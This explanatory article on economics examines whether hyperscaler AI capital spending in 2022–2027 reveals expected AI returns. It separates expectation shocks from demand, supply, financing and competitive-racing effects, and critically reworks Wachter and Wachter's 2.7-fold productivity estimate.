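# Separating expectation signals from demand, supply and financing shocks in AI capital spending data

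## The indicators and the shocks that can move them

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Most AI capex comes from five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capex at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Its figure for 2026, $755 billion, equals 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

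Many investors and forecasters read sums like these as evidence of what companies expect AI to earn, since a firm that spends hundreds of billions presumably expects the money back. But spending also rises when customers pay more for computing today, when chips become easier to get (or more expensive), when credit gets cheaper, or when a company fears losing ground to a rival. Accounting changes can also move the reported number. Microsoft lowered its published capex forecast twice in the second half of 2026, both times for reasons unrelated to what it expects AI to earn. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect about $175 billion for the calendar year, because an accounting change would move some data-center leases out of capex. Its plans had not otherwise changed. By October the forecast was $170 billion, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes that cut to late deliveries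 of capacity from third parties.

### What the four indicators measure

Companies report capex quarterly, which covers equipment and buildings they have received or paid for. Their guidance usually extends only to the end of the year, but in October 2026 Alphabet and Amazon promised higher spending in 2027, without giving a number.

Chip orders come before capex because a hyperscaler may order processors many months before they arrive, and the order enters capex around delivery. Outsiders can see orders through the revenue that suppliers such as Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, report as they ship, and through the purchase commitments that buyers disclose. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the total from Alphabet's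 filing as $1.08 trillion, stretching past 2031. This is about five times Alphabet's capex for 2026, but it also covers inventory and energy, so it gives only an upper limit on Alphabet's chip orders.

Power contracts extend even further into the future, since an agreement to buy electricity can run for a decade or longer and the plant or grid connection behind it may take years to finish. They are also closely tied to the supply bottleneck. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in late 2025 that for several years the company had been shorter of space and power for its chips than of the chips themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

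The cost of capital is the return that investors require for supplying funds. For debt, it is the yield on a government bond plus a credit spread, the extra yield that a company pays over a government bond of the same maturity. For shares, it cannot be observed directly, so analysts infer it from prices and profit forecasts. Bond and share prices respond to news long before quarterly accounts do. They also matter more to the hyperscalers than they used to. A company that pays for everything out of its own cash can largely ignore the bond market, but capex now takes up more of the hyperscalers' operating cash. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Fitzgerald puts the combined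 free cash flow (operating cash left after capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

### The 2026 totals, and why they differ

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance (October) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | Guidance is for cash spending; the quarterly figure adds finance leases |
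| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Cash purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | Purchases plus new finance leases |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Cash purchases plus principal repaid on finance leases |
| Four companies | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | |

The quarterly total is 84% higher than a year earlier. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter list for Oracle brings the 2026 forecast to between $785 billion and $805 billion. Their own forecast was $755 billion, lower mainly because Amazon and Alphabet have raised their guidance since. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion by the data company FactSet, but that estimate uses a different definition that includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

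Leases account for much of the disagreement. Accountants treat a finance lease as a purchase on credit and an operating lease as rent, and only finance leases can enter capex. The classification depends partly on how much of the asset's life the lease covers. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Under the longer assumption, a 15-year lease covers 60% of a building's life instead of all of it, so it is treated as rent and drops out of capex, although the contract and the building are the same. Microsoft counts a finance lease in capex when the lease begins, while Meta (2026) counts the principal as it repays it, so identical leases would enter the two companies' capex in different years.

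Prepayments matter most at Oracle, where some customers pay in advance or bring their own processors. Wachter and Wachter use Oracle's reported capex, which leaves out those arrangements. Financial years also differ, with Oracle's ending in May and Microsoft's in June, so Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release covers the quarter to September 2026. In the Wachter and Wachter series, Microsoft's $65 billion for 2025 covers the year to June 2025, while analysts compiled the $175 billion figure for 2026. Comparing the two probably overstates how fast Microsoft's spending grew.

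It is also unclear how much of the capital spending goes to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest includes items such as warehouses. The five-company total excludes the roughly $38 billion that specialist data-center companies such as CoreWeave spent in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count, and a hyperscaler that rents from them records the rent as an operating expense. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that official statistical categories cover a broad technology sector in which AI cannot be singled out, and that hyperscalers do not separate AI from other cloud revenue.

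### The investment rule

Reading expectations out of capex requires a theory of why firms invest, and nearly every attempt starts from the same condition. Suppose a firm buys one more unit of computing equipment at price p. Over the next year the unit brings in M, the extra revenue it earns after running costs, which economists call its marginal product (here in money terms). A fraction δ of the unit wears out or becomes obsolete. The rest has a resale value of (1 − δ)(1 + g)p, where g is the yearly growth in equipment prices. Investors require a return r. The purchase breaks even when the price equals the discounted value of what the firm has a year later:

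p = [E(M) + (1 − δ)(1 + g)p] / (1 + r)

E(M) is the value of M that the firm expects. If the right-hand side is larger than p, the firm gains by buying another unit, and goes on buying until the additional units earn less. Rearranging gives the rule:

E(M) = p[r + δ − (1 − δ)g]

The right-hand side is the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of holding the unit. Wachter and Wachter use the simplest version, in which the price stays at 1, so the expected marginal product equals r + δ. Corporate tax multiplies the user cost by (1 − τD)/(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate and D is the present value of the depreciation deductions on a dollar of equipment. When the law lets firms deduct the whole price at once, D equals 1 and so does the factor.

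Alphabet generally writes off its servers over six years, which makes δ about 17%. If r is 10%, a dollar of servers costs 27 cents a year to hold. A data center with a 25-year life has a δ of 4% and costs 14 cents. If r rises by one percentage point, the user cost rises by 7% for the building and by less than 4% for the server, so borrowing costs matter more for buildings. Price expectations matter more for servers. If the firm expects server prices to rise 10% over the next year, the user cost drops from 27 cents to 18, and buying early makes sense even if the firm has learned nothing new about AI.

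### How each shock raises spending

A structural shock is an unforeseen change with one economic cause. To see what each one does to spending, take the formula for desired capital that Wachter and Wachter derive from the rule:

K = z[αΩ/(r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here z is the current productivity of AI capital, α is capital's share of output, and Ω reflects the chance that productivity jumps. If productivity has a probability P of rising by a factor of J next year, then Ω = 1 − P + P·J^(1 − α).

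An expectation shock, which macroeconomists call a news shock, raises P and leaves z unchanged. If α is one third and managers come to see a 10% chance of productivity doubling within the year, Ω rises to about 1.06 and desired capital rises by about 9%. A firm that had been replacing 17% of its equipment each year now has to buy that 17% plus the extra 9%, so a 10% chance of doubling raises its spending by more than half.

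A current-demand shock is a change in what customers will pay for computing now. A positive shock raises z in the formula. A 9% increase in z produces the same 9% increase in desired capital and the same jump in spending as the expectation shock, so capex alone cannot distinguish the two. Any response to current demand also depends on a forecast that the demand will last, because equipment ordered today earns nothing until next year. The two shocks differ in whether the returns have begun to appear.

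Supply shocks change the cost or availability of chips, memory, buildings or power. A company that has waited a year for processors records more capex when they arrive, even if the amount of capital it wants has not changed. Higher component prices can also raise capex. In the formula, each 1% increase in the user cost reduces desired capital by 1.5%, which lowers total spending, but a company that has already put up the building and signed customers cannot cut its purchases that quickly. Microsoft said that its $41 billion of capex in the June quarter included the effect of higher component prices, and 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that memory and storage costs also pushed up the September figure.

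A financing shock changes the cost or availability of funds for reasons unrelated to the projects themselves, and it works through r. When lenders accept a lower return because they think better of the projects, that counts as a change in expectations. Policy interest rates look like a poor explanation for the third quarter of 2026, since the Federal Reserve raised its target range by a quarter point, to 3.75–4%, on September 16. Credit spreads could have moved differently.

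The rule fails when companies also invest for strategic reasons. Suppose two hyperscalers are each deciding whether to spend $100 billion. If both build, they share $150 billion of new business and each loses $25 billion. If only one builds, it wins $110 billion of new business and takes another $40 billion from its rival, leaving it $50 billion ahead and the rival $40 billion behind. Building is better whatever the other company does, so together they spend $200 billion to earn $150 billion. An observer applying the rule would infer expectations of at least $200 billion in new business. With this motive, a firm invests until E(M) + S equals the user cost, where M counts only business that is new to the industry and S is the business that a unit of investment takes from rivals or keeps them from taking. Without an estimate of S, capex gives only an upper limit on E(M).

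### Tobin's q and time to build

The economist James Tobin proposed using stock prices to make the same comparison. Tobin's q is the market value of a firm's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q exceeds 1, a dollar of new equipment adds more than a dollar to the firm's value, so the firm should invest. Because fast expansion is costly, it invests gradually, but faster the further q is above 1. In theory, investment depends on the q of the next data center, but stock prices give only an average for everything the company owns. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so Meta's q mostly reflects its advertising business. It also rises when investors accept a lower return, regardless of what they think of AI.

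Time to build is the lag between deciding on an asset and using it. The lag is short for servers, and Hood told investors in July 2026 that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors fairly quickly if demand weakened. Buildings take longer. Wachter and Wachter note that Microsoft's leases on facilities not yet in use grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates running to fiscal 2031. One quarter's capex therefore mixes server orders a few months old with building decisions that may be years old. The lag also determines how far ahead a firm's beliefs affect its current investment. In the formula above, with no lags or adjustment costs beyond a year, only next year's probability P affects investment. When it is expensive to build quickly, the firm also has to consider later years.

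### Whose expectations, and of what

Capex and guidance come from managers, who know their order books and have reasons to sound confident. Amazon's management said in October that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Share prices reflect the views of shareholders, who can sell quickly and who gain if the company does well. Lenders receive at most their interest and principal, so credit spreads depend mainly on the risk of loss, and a bond's price may barely change even after a lot of good news. Chip and memory makers act on their own expectations when they decide whether to add factories.

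Some capex also depends on what customers expect to earn and whether they can pay. Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, said in 2025 that the company bought short-lived equipment such as processors to match the length of customer contracts. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had $677 billion of signed commercial contracts that it had not yet recognized as revenue. In June, its commercial contracts, including those for office software, had an average duration of 2.3 years. Buildings last much longer, so Microsoft relies on its own forecast for the later years.

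The word "return" can refer to three different quantities. In the investment rule, E(M) is what managers expect the equipment to earn and r is what investors demand. Finance textbooks often call r the expected return, so a statement that "expected returns on AI shares have risen" could refer to either one. The difference matters because a higher r lowers investment. Realized returns are the third quantity. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% in the September quarter, and Microsoft had said in July that it was selling new capacity almost as soon as it switched it on. That is good evidence about equipment installed during a shortage, but capacity that opens in 2028 will open alongside other companies' new capacity, perhaps at lower prices. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate short payback periods for AI data centers, assuming current utilization and prices.

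### Identification

Economists have long had to separate causes that move the same numbers, and the textbook case is supply and demand. Let buyers want a − b·price + u processors and let makers offer c + d·price + v, where u and v are independent shocks to demand and supply. The market clears at

price = (a − c + u − v)/(b + d)

An analyst who has many months of data and regresses quantity on price obtains a slope of

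[d·Var(u) − b·Var(v)] / [Var(u) + Var(v)]

where Var is the variance, the typical size of the shocks. If only demand shifts, the slope is d and the data trace out the supply curve. If only supply shifts, the slope is −b and they trace out demand. When b equals d and the shocks are equally large, the slope is zero, and the analyst finds no relation at all in a market where both curves behave normally. More data does not help, because every new month contains the same mixture.

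Identification is the use of assumptions and outside data to attribute a movement in an indicator to one shock. One method uses an instrument, a source of variation that moves one shock and is unrelated to the others. For example, a fire at a memory factory shifts supply but not demand, so the resulting change in quantity divided by the change in price gives the slope of demand. Another method, the event study, measures how prices move in the minutes or days around a dated piece of news, assuming that little else happens in that window. Sign restrictions require only assumptions about the directions in which shocks move price and quantity. If both rise, demand must have shifted out by more than supply did. Vector autoregressions, which track several series together over time, can combine such assumptions.

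### Predicted signs

The investment rule and the supply-and-demand diagram together give a prediction for each shock. Each shock below is in the direction that raises investment. A question mark means theory allows either sign.

| Shock | Computing capacity bought | Price of renting compute | Hyperscaler share prices | Credit spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected returns | + | ? | + | ? |
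| Stronger current demand | + | + | + | − |
| Cheaper or more plentiful chips and power | + | − | ? | ? |
| Cheaper funds | + | − once capacity opens | + | − |
| Stronger strategic motive | + | − once capacity opens | − | + |

Higher expected returns can raise or lower today's rental price for computing. AI labs that foresee larger payoffs raise it by renting more computing now to train models, while hyperscalers that build ahead of customer demand lower it once the new capacity opens. The effect on the credit spread is unclear because better prospects make default less likely, while the borrowing that pays for construction makes it more likely. Enough borrowing could even reverse the credit spread's minus sign under current demand. Cheaper chips reduce a hyperscaler's costs but also reduce what it can charge for its existing servers. The signs for the strategic motive assume that shareholders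 and lenders recognize that the race is driving the spending.

The capacity column has a plus in every row, so a rise in capex, however large, fits all five explanations. The rental price helps separate demand from supply, and share prices help identify the strategic motive. The most important distinction is between expectations and current demand, but their rows differ only by two question marks.

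### Separating expectations from current demand

Comparing spot and contract prices can help separate a rise in current demand from news about future demand, because the two shocks affect different years. Suppose the spot price, the price of renting a processor for immediate use, is $2 an hour and everyone expects it to stay there, so a three-year contract also costs about $2 an hour. If current demand jumps and the increase is expected to last a year, the spot price might rise to $3 and the contract price to roughly $2.33, the average of 3, 2 and 2. If news arrives that demand will be strong from next year on, the spot price stays at $2 and the contract price rises to roughly $2.67, the average of 2, 3 and 3. A contract price that rises above the spot price therefore suggests a change in expectations, while a spot price that rises above the contract price suggests strong current demand or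 a current shortage.

This test has more data on posted prices than on negotiated ones. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that cloud companies post hourly prices on their websites, while large customers negotiate their own terms, which often stay private. However, Hood said in July that the imbalance between supply and demand was visible in spot prices. That is evidence of present scarcity, but not of conditions in 2029.

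A second comparison is between long-lived and short-lived assets. Expectations about distant years should shift spending toward buildings and power, while present demand should shift it toward servers, which a company can install in months. On this measure, Microsoft seems to have shifted toward present demand. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), short-lived assets made up about three quarters of its capex in the September 2026 quarter, compared with half in the same quarter of 2025. Total capex rose 30%, which implies that long-lived spending fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion.

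That fall is unreliable evidence. The longer assumed life for data centers took effect at the start of that quarter and moved building leases out of capex. Higher memory prices raised the server share, and late third-party deliveries may have lowered the building share. Microsoft might also have been filling buildings it ordered years earlier. Alphabet put 35% of its technical spending into data centers in the same quarter and shows no sign of giving up long-term investment. Its commitments running past 2031 are harder to explain by this year's customer demand than any quarter's server purchases are.

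## What the Wachter and Wachter estimate reads from capital spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the hedge fund Point72, make the strongest case for treating capex as a measure of belief. Their June 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe from what they choose. They estimate that the AI sector must have become about 2.7 times more productive for the spending to pay off.

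The calculation has few steps, so a reader can change one assumption and see how the answer changes. Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator* is a spreadsheet for this, though a pocket calculator is enough for the central formula.

### The two-sector model

The economy in the model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces output Y from capital K and productivity z:

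Y = z^(1 − α) K^α

Capital's share of output, α, is one third. In the AI sector, productivity, z, occasionally jumps, which the paper calls a rare boom. Economists had used similar models for rare disasters, assuming that a disaster destroys capital and productivity in the same proportion, so firms have no reason to change how much they invest. An AI boom raises productivity but not the existing stock of servers. Each server then earns more than it costs to hold, so firms buy more.

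Firms stop buying capital when the last purchase has a net present value of zero, which is the break-even point of the investment rule in the previous section. The formula for desired capital is therefore the same, K = z[αΩ/(r + δ)]^(1/(1 − α)). If firms see no chance of a further boom, Ω equals 1 and desired capital is proportional to productivity, z.

The required return r, the depreciation rate δ and the capital share α all cancel when desired capital after the boom is divided by desired capital before it. Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15%, taken from a range of 10% to 25% in research by the fund manager Vanguard, but any other constant would give the same multiple. This helps because nobody observes the return that hyperscalers demand on a data center. But r cancels only if it was the same before and after the boom, and the capex data cannot show whether it was.

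The data also cannot show whether the companies are investing rationally. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), a listener asked Jessica Wachter whether the paper assumes rational investment. She agreed that it does, and said that if companies were investing without thinking about the future, "that would be a problem for our story."

### From $2,452 billion to a multiple of 2.7

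The calculation starts with K₀, the capital stock that the five hyperscalers owned before the boom. A firm whose capital stock is constant buys just enough to replace what wears out, so its stock equals its yearly spending divided by the depreciation rate δ. The five spent $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts four years, δ is 25% and K₀ is $620 billion.

Spending over 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, the sum of 226, 381, 755 and 1,090. Wachter and Wachter assume that the boom happened just before 2024, that companies bought all the missing capital in the first year, and that for the next three years they only replaced worn-out equipment. If m is the multiple by which productivity rose, then

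total spending = K₀[m − (1 − δ)] + 3δmK₀

and solving for m gives

m = (total spending / K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The arithmetic is right. A multiple of 2.69 raises the desired stock to $1,667 billion. At the start, $465 billion of the old stock is still in use, so companies buy $1,202 billion in the first year. They then buy about $417 billion in each of the next three years, for a total of $2,452 billion.

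Actual spending was lowest in 2024 and has risen every year since, whereas in the formula it falls by two thirds after the first year. Wachter and Wachter accept that their simple version will not match this timing, but the timing affects the answer because equipment bought in 2027 has had no time to wear out. If purchases are added up year by year and a quarter of the stock is written off each year, the five companies own $2,162 billion of capital at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times what they started with. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for versions in which the catch-up comes late.

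The 2027 figure is also a forecast, and it makes up 44% of the total. No hyperscaler had published a number for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each company's spending from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets. Running the formula on 2024–2026 alone gives a multiple of 1.96. If spending in 2027 matches the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the multiple is 2.4. Guidance for 2026 has since risen to about $795 billion, but using that total raises the estimated multiple only from 2.69 to 2.73.

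The starting stock is uncertain too, because hyperscaler capex includes spending unrelated to AI, as the Federal Reserve (2026) also points out. If $50 billion a year was unrelated to AI throughout the period, the AI stock started at $420 billion and the multiple is 3.5. Assuming that capital lasts longer lowers the multiple. Data-center buildings last for decades, and an average depreciation rate of 15% gives a starting stock of $1,033 billion and a multiple of 2.2. Wachter and Wachter report this result but keep 2.7 as their main figure, arguing that the boom is a real change in productivity and should not depend on accounting conventions. That defense is weak, because 2.7 also depends on an assumed depreciation rate, in this case 25%.

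### What the multiple measures

The 2.7-fold multiple applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of output before the boom. It also overstates the increase in output per server. Because z enters the production function with an exponent of two thirds, a 2.7-fold rise in z raises output by 93% if the capital stock stays fixed. The rest of the increase in output comes from the additional servers that firms then buy.

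The model's AI sector sells its output at a fixed price, so a current-demand shock raises productivity, z, just as a technical breakthrough would. The main calculation also sets the chance of further booms to about zero for the years it covers and treats the spending as a response to a boom that has already happened. The 2.7 is therefore a belief about current returns and contains no expectation shock, as defined earlier.

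### The GDP scenarios

Wachter and Wachter obtain their GDP figures by assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030, which gives three outcomes. Before the first boom, the AI sector's share of output was 3.1%.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added GDP | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441 billion |
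| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% rather than estimating it. Their reasons are that a coin toss is the most uncertain bet possible and that forecasts of advanced AI disagree by decades. The probability-weighted average gain is 26%, and more than half of it comes from the singularity scenario. If the chance is 10% each year instead of 50%, the average falls to 8.5%. Only the moderate scenario mainly reflects the capex data, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, also calls it the most useful one for decisions.

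In the moderate scenario, the AI sector's yearly output rises from about $740 billion to $2,040 billion, a gain of $1.3 trillion in a $24 trillion economy. But the equipment lasts only four years, so yearly replacement spending also rises, from $155 billion to $441 billion. After subtracting that increase, the gain is about 4.2% of the economy's output.

Investment also falls in this scenario. The $441 billion is 60% below the estimate for 2027, even though the boom was real and every manager was right about it. A large drop in capex at the end of the decade would therefore not show that the companies had been mistaken, because they might have finished catching up. Jessica Wachter expects that this outcome would feel like a disappointment because many people hope for the further booms.

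For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer a 4% yearly chance of a boom from the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trades at about 94 times its dividends. If investors require an 8% return, that price makes sense only if dividends grow by about 7% a year forever, and a 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives about that much growth on average. This attributes all of the growth implied by share prices to AI booms, which seems generous. The long-run figures, such as a 30% average gain by 2050 in the moderate scenario, depend on this assumption.

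### Other readings of the same spending

The multiple of 2.7 follows from the spending only if the assumptions about prices, the required return and the chance of further booms all hold. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives the following multiples.

| Assumption | Implied rise in current productivity |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.69 |
| 20% of spending is higher prices, which companies did not foresee | 2.24 |
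| 20% of spending is higher prices, which companies did foresee | 3.13 |
| Required return falls from 15% to 12% | 2.39 |
| Required return rises from 15% to 18% | 3.00 |
| Companies see a 50% yearly chance of another equal boom | 1.89 |

If a fifth of the money went to higher prices for chips, memory and construction, real purchases were $1,962 billion and the formula gives a multiple of 2.24. That multiple would be right for companies that had already put up their buildings and signed customers when prices rose, because they made their plans at the old prices.

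Higher component prices do not necessarily weaken the case for strong expectations if companies knew what they would pay. If a fifth of spending is due to higher prices, equipment that used to cost $80 now costs $100, so each unit has to earn 25% more to justify its price. A firm facing that increase would normally want 28% less capital. If it still buys enough to reach 2.24 times its old stock, it must believe that productivity has risen by a factor of 3.13. Much therefore depends on when companies committed to their purchases, and measured prices for chips and memory help only if the order dates are also known.

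In the required-return case, r falls by three percentage points, which lowers the user cost of capital from 40 cents on the dollar to 37. Desired capital then rises by 12% for reasons unrelated to AI, so productivity needs to have risen only 2.39 times.

The chance of further booms makes the biggest difference of the three. Capital takes a year to install, so if companies already see a 50% chance each year of another boom as large as the one they have had, they build ahead of it. In the formula, Ω rises to about 1.26, which by itself increases desired capital by 42%. Productivity then needs to have risen to 1.89 times its earlier level, since 1.89 × 1.42 is about 2.69. A 10% chance lowers that multiple only to 2.4. Such high odds can last only a few years in this model, because a permanent chance above about 9% of a 2.7-fold boom would make AI firms infinitely valuable at a required return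 of 15%.

Even if productivity had not risen at all, a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump next year would justify exactly the same spending. The capex data therefore fit either a large boom that has already happened, with no further boom expected, or no boom so far and very large expectations. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge in their slides that the size of the boom and the probability of future ones are partly mixed together, and that separating them would lower the estimate.

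If no further boom comes, companies that built for a 2.7-fold rise would have about the right amount of capital, but companies that built for a 1.89-fold rise plus a 50% chance of another would own $1,667 billion of capital and want only $1,172 billion, so 30% of it would be surplus. The moderate scenario would add about 2.8% to GDP, roughly half the published figure.

Combining the unforeseen price rise, the lower required return and the 50% chance gives a multiple of about 1.6. Factors that raise the estimate, such as late spending and a smaller starting stock, could offset much of that. Supply limits also raise it. Windfall Trust notes that the estimate would be conservative if companies cannot get all the computing equipment they want, because they would then own less capital than they want.

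### Why interest rates matter so little

A three-point fall in the required return is a big change in financial markets, but it lowers the multiple only from 2.69 to 2.39 because AI equipment wears out quickly. Holding a dollar of servers costs 40 cents a year, and 25 cents of that is depreciation, which doesn't depend on the return investors require. Cutting the other 15 cents to 12 lowers the total by only 7.5%. Desired capital is more sensitive for buildings, as the user-cost examples showed. At a depreciation rate of 5%, the same change raises it by 28%, compared with 12% for servers.

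Under the paper's assumptions, a lower required return cannot explain the surge alone. Even at a required return of zero, companies would want only about twice as much capital as before, and explaining the whole increase would take a return of −4%. This result depends on a capital share (α) of one third, which is normal for a whole economy but probably too low for a business made up mostly of data centers. If α were two thirds, a fall in the required return from 15% to 12% would reduce the multiple to 2.1, and a fall to just under 4% would explain all of the spending without any boom.

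Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return rose, if it changed at all. They base this on a second model, in which investors demand a higher return on shares because AI booms make the economy riskier. With a standard degree of risk aversion, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises by about three percentage points in the limiting case where the AI sector has taken over the whole economy, but by only 0.03 points in the moderate scenario. This is a theoretical argument about the direction of the change, and data on actual borrowing conditions would have to come from bond and lease markets.

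Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe the same difficulty with share prices. An AI share that looks too expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have the wrong model of the return investors require, and any test for mispricing also tests that model. Similarly, concluding from capex that managers believe in a 2.7-fold boom means assuming a constant required return.

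### Task-based estimates

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on growth start from jobs rather than spending. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks in the economy that AI can affect, the share of those worth automating within ten years, the labor cost saved on each, and labor's share of total costs. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists his published results as gains of 0.53% or 0.66% over a decade in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined.

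The moderate scenario's 5.4% is about eight times as large as Acemoglu's figure, but it includes the output that comes from adding capital, which his leaves out. If capital is held fixed, Wachter and Wachter's boom raises AI output by 93% and the whole economy's output by about 2.9%, roughly four times Acemoglu's larger figure. Their model leaves out the benefits of cheaper AI to other industries, which makes the GDP gain too small, as Jessica Wachter agreed on the June call. But it also holds the rest of the economy's output fixed, which makes the gain too large if AI companies earn part of their revenue by replacing software or services that others used to sell.

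The low estimates are less settled than this comparison suggests. Acemoglu relied on experiments with early chatbots and assumed modest savings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which gains on individual tasks were usually 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies. In the same list of estimates, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect AI to add 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points to growth each year for a decade, which compounds to 7–14%.

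*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of Acemoglu's method and reaches a much larger estimate. The study measured how much newer models helped people with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, then extrapolated the trend to an average gain of 175% per task over the coming decade. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a labor share of 57% gives about 20%. The calculation omits one of Acemoglu's four factors by treating every exposed task as worth automating, so the result is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Still, it equals the transformative scenario. The study is an exception to Wachter and Wachter's claim that investment data imply far greater gains than task-based studies do, even recent ones. The difference between investment-based and task-based estimates comes largely from how capable one expects AI models to become.

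### Bubbles and races

Wachter and Wachter say that their number measures what managers believe, and that managers can be wrong. Companies laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and customers may turn out to be unwilling to pay for more AI. The companies' investments would then be worth less than they cost, their share prices would fall, and some might miss interest payments or go bankrupt. The slides describe 2.7 as a lower bound on the boom managers must believe in if the companies expect no excess profits, and elsewhere as an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be too optimistic. But if managers avoid risk or prefer a quiet life, they invest less than their beliefs would justify and the multiple is too low.

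Racing is a more serious problem for the method, because it can produce too much investment even when nobody is mistaken about the technology. Wachter and Wachter take the argument from a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes everything. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each gets a share equal to its share of total spending. Each does best by spending $160 billion, so together they spend $800 billion, and each receives $200 billion. The last dollar each company spends brings it one dollar, which passes the test of zero net present value, but that dollar comes entirely from the other four. If all five had spent half as much, their shares would have been the same and together they would have saved $400 billion.

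The Wachters mention that a race can also go wrong if the companies expect market shares that add up to more than 100%. In the example, five companies that each expected a third of the $1 trillion market would together be counting on $1.67 trillion of revenue.

Wachter and Wachter respond by calculating the multiple for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These results support their conclusion that the implied boom is large even for single companies, but they don't answer the objection. The calculation applies the same formula to smaller sums, and the average of the five results, weighted by starting capital, is exactly 2.69. A company that plans to take customers from its rivals will have a high multiple, and adding the companies together counts those customers as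 new business. The differences between companies mostly reflect how much each was spending in 2022. Oracle spent $5 billion that year, so almost any serious AI program would give it a large multiple, while Amazon's low figure partly reflects its warehouses.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, have tried to measure the excess. *The AI investment race* (2026) models the buildout as a contest for a few dominant positions and fits the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, because extra capacity then does less to expand the market and more to divide it up. Dividing the $2,452 billion by 1.5 before applying the Wachters' formula gives a multiple of 1.9,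 and dividing it by three gives 1.2. This roughly combines two different models, but it suggests that a race could account for much of the apparent boom. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS reached a similar conclusion in its annual report, finding that the sector's total surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up.

The Wachters reply that market power could push the estimate the other way. A company that dominates its market knows that adding capacity will lower the price of everything it sells, so it builds less than a competitive industry would. If hyperscalers are holding back and still spending $2,452 billion, they must expect a larger boom. For example, if each additional unit of computing brought in only 80% of its selling price because it drove prices down, the multiple would be about 3.8. Economists have long studied both effects. In *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative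 Market Structures*, Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert found that new technology for natural resources develops too slowly under a monopoly and can develop too fast when companies compete for patents.

Market power affects the multiple only if it has changed. The multiple compares capital after the boom with capital before it, so a constant degree of market power cancels, as does a constant required return. The hyperscalers were already very large in 2022, and they would need to be holding back more now than they were then. Their behavior makes that hard to believe. On the June call, Jessica Wachter described them as "viciously competing" and pointed out that a monopolist limits supply in order to charge more. Racing also matters only if it has intensified since 2022, which is easier to believe of companies whose spending has grown fivefold. They might be racing now in the hope of holding back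 later, once their rivals have given up, and then both effects would apply at different times.

Capital spending data alone cannot show how much of the increase in spending is due to racing, but a fall in a company's share price when it announces a larger budget would suggest racing.

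## Share prices after the October 2026 earnings reports

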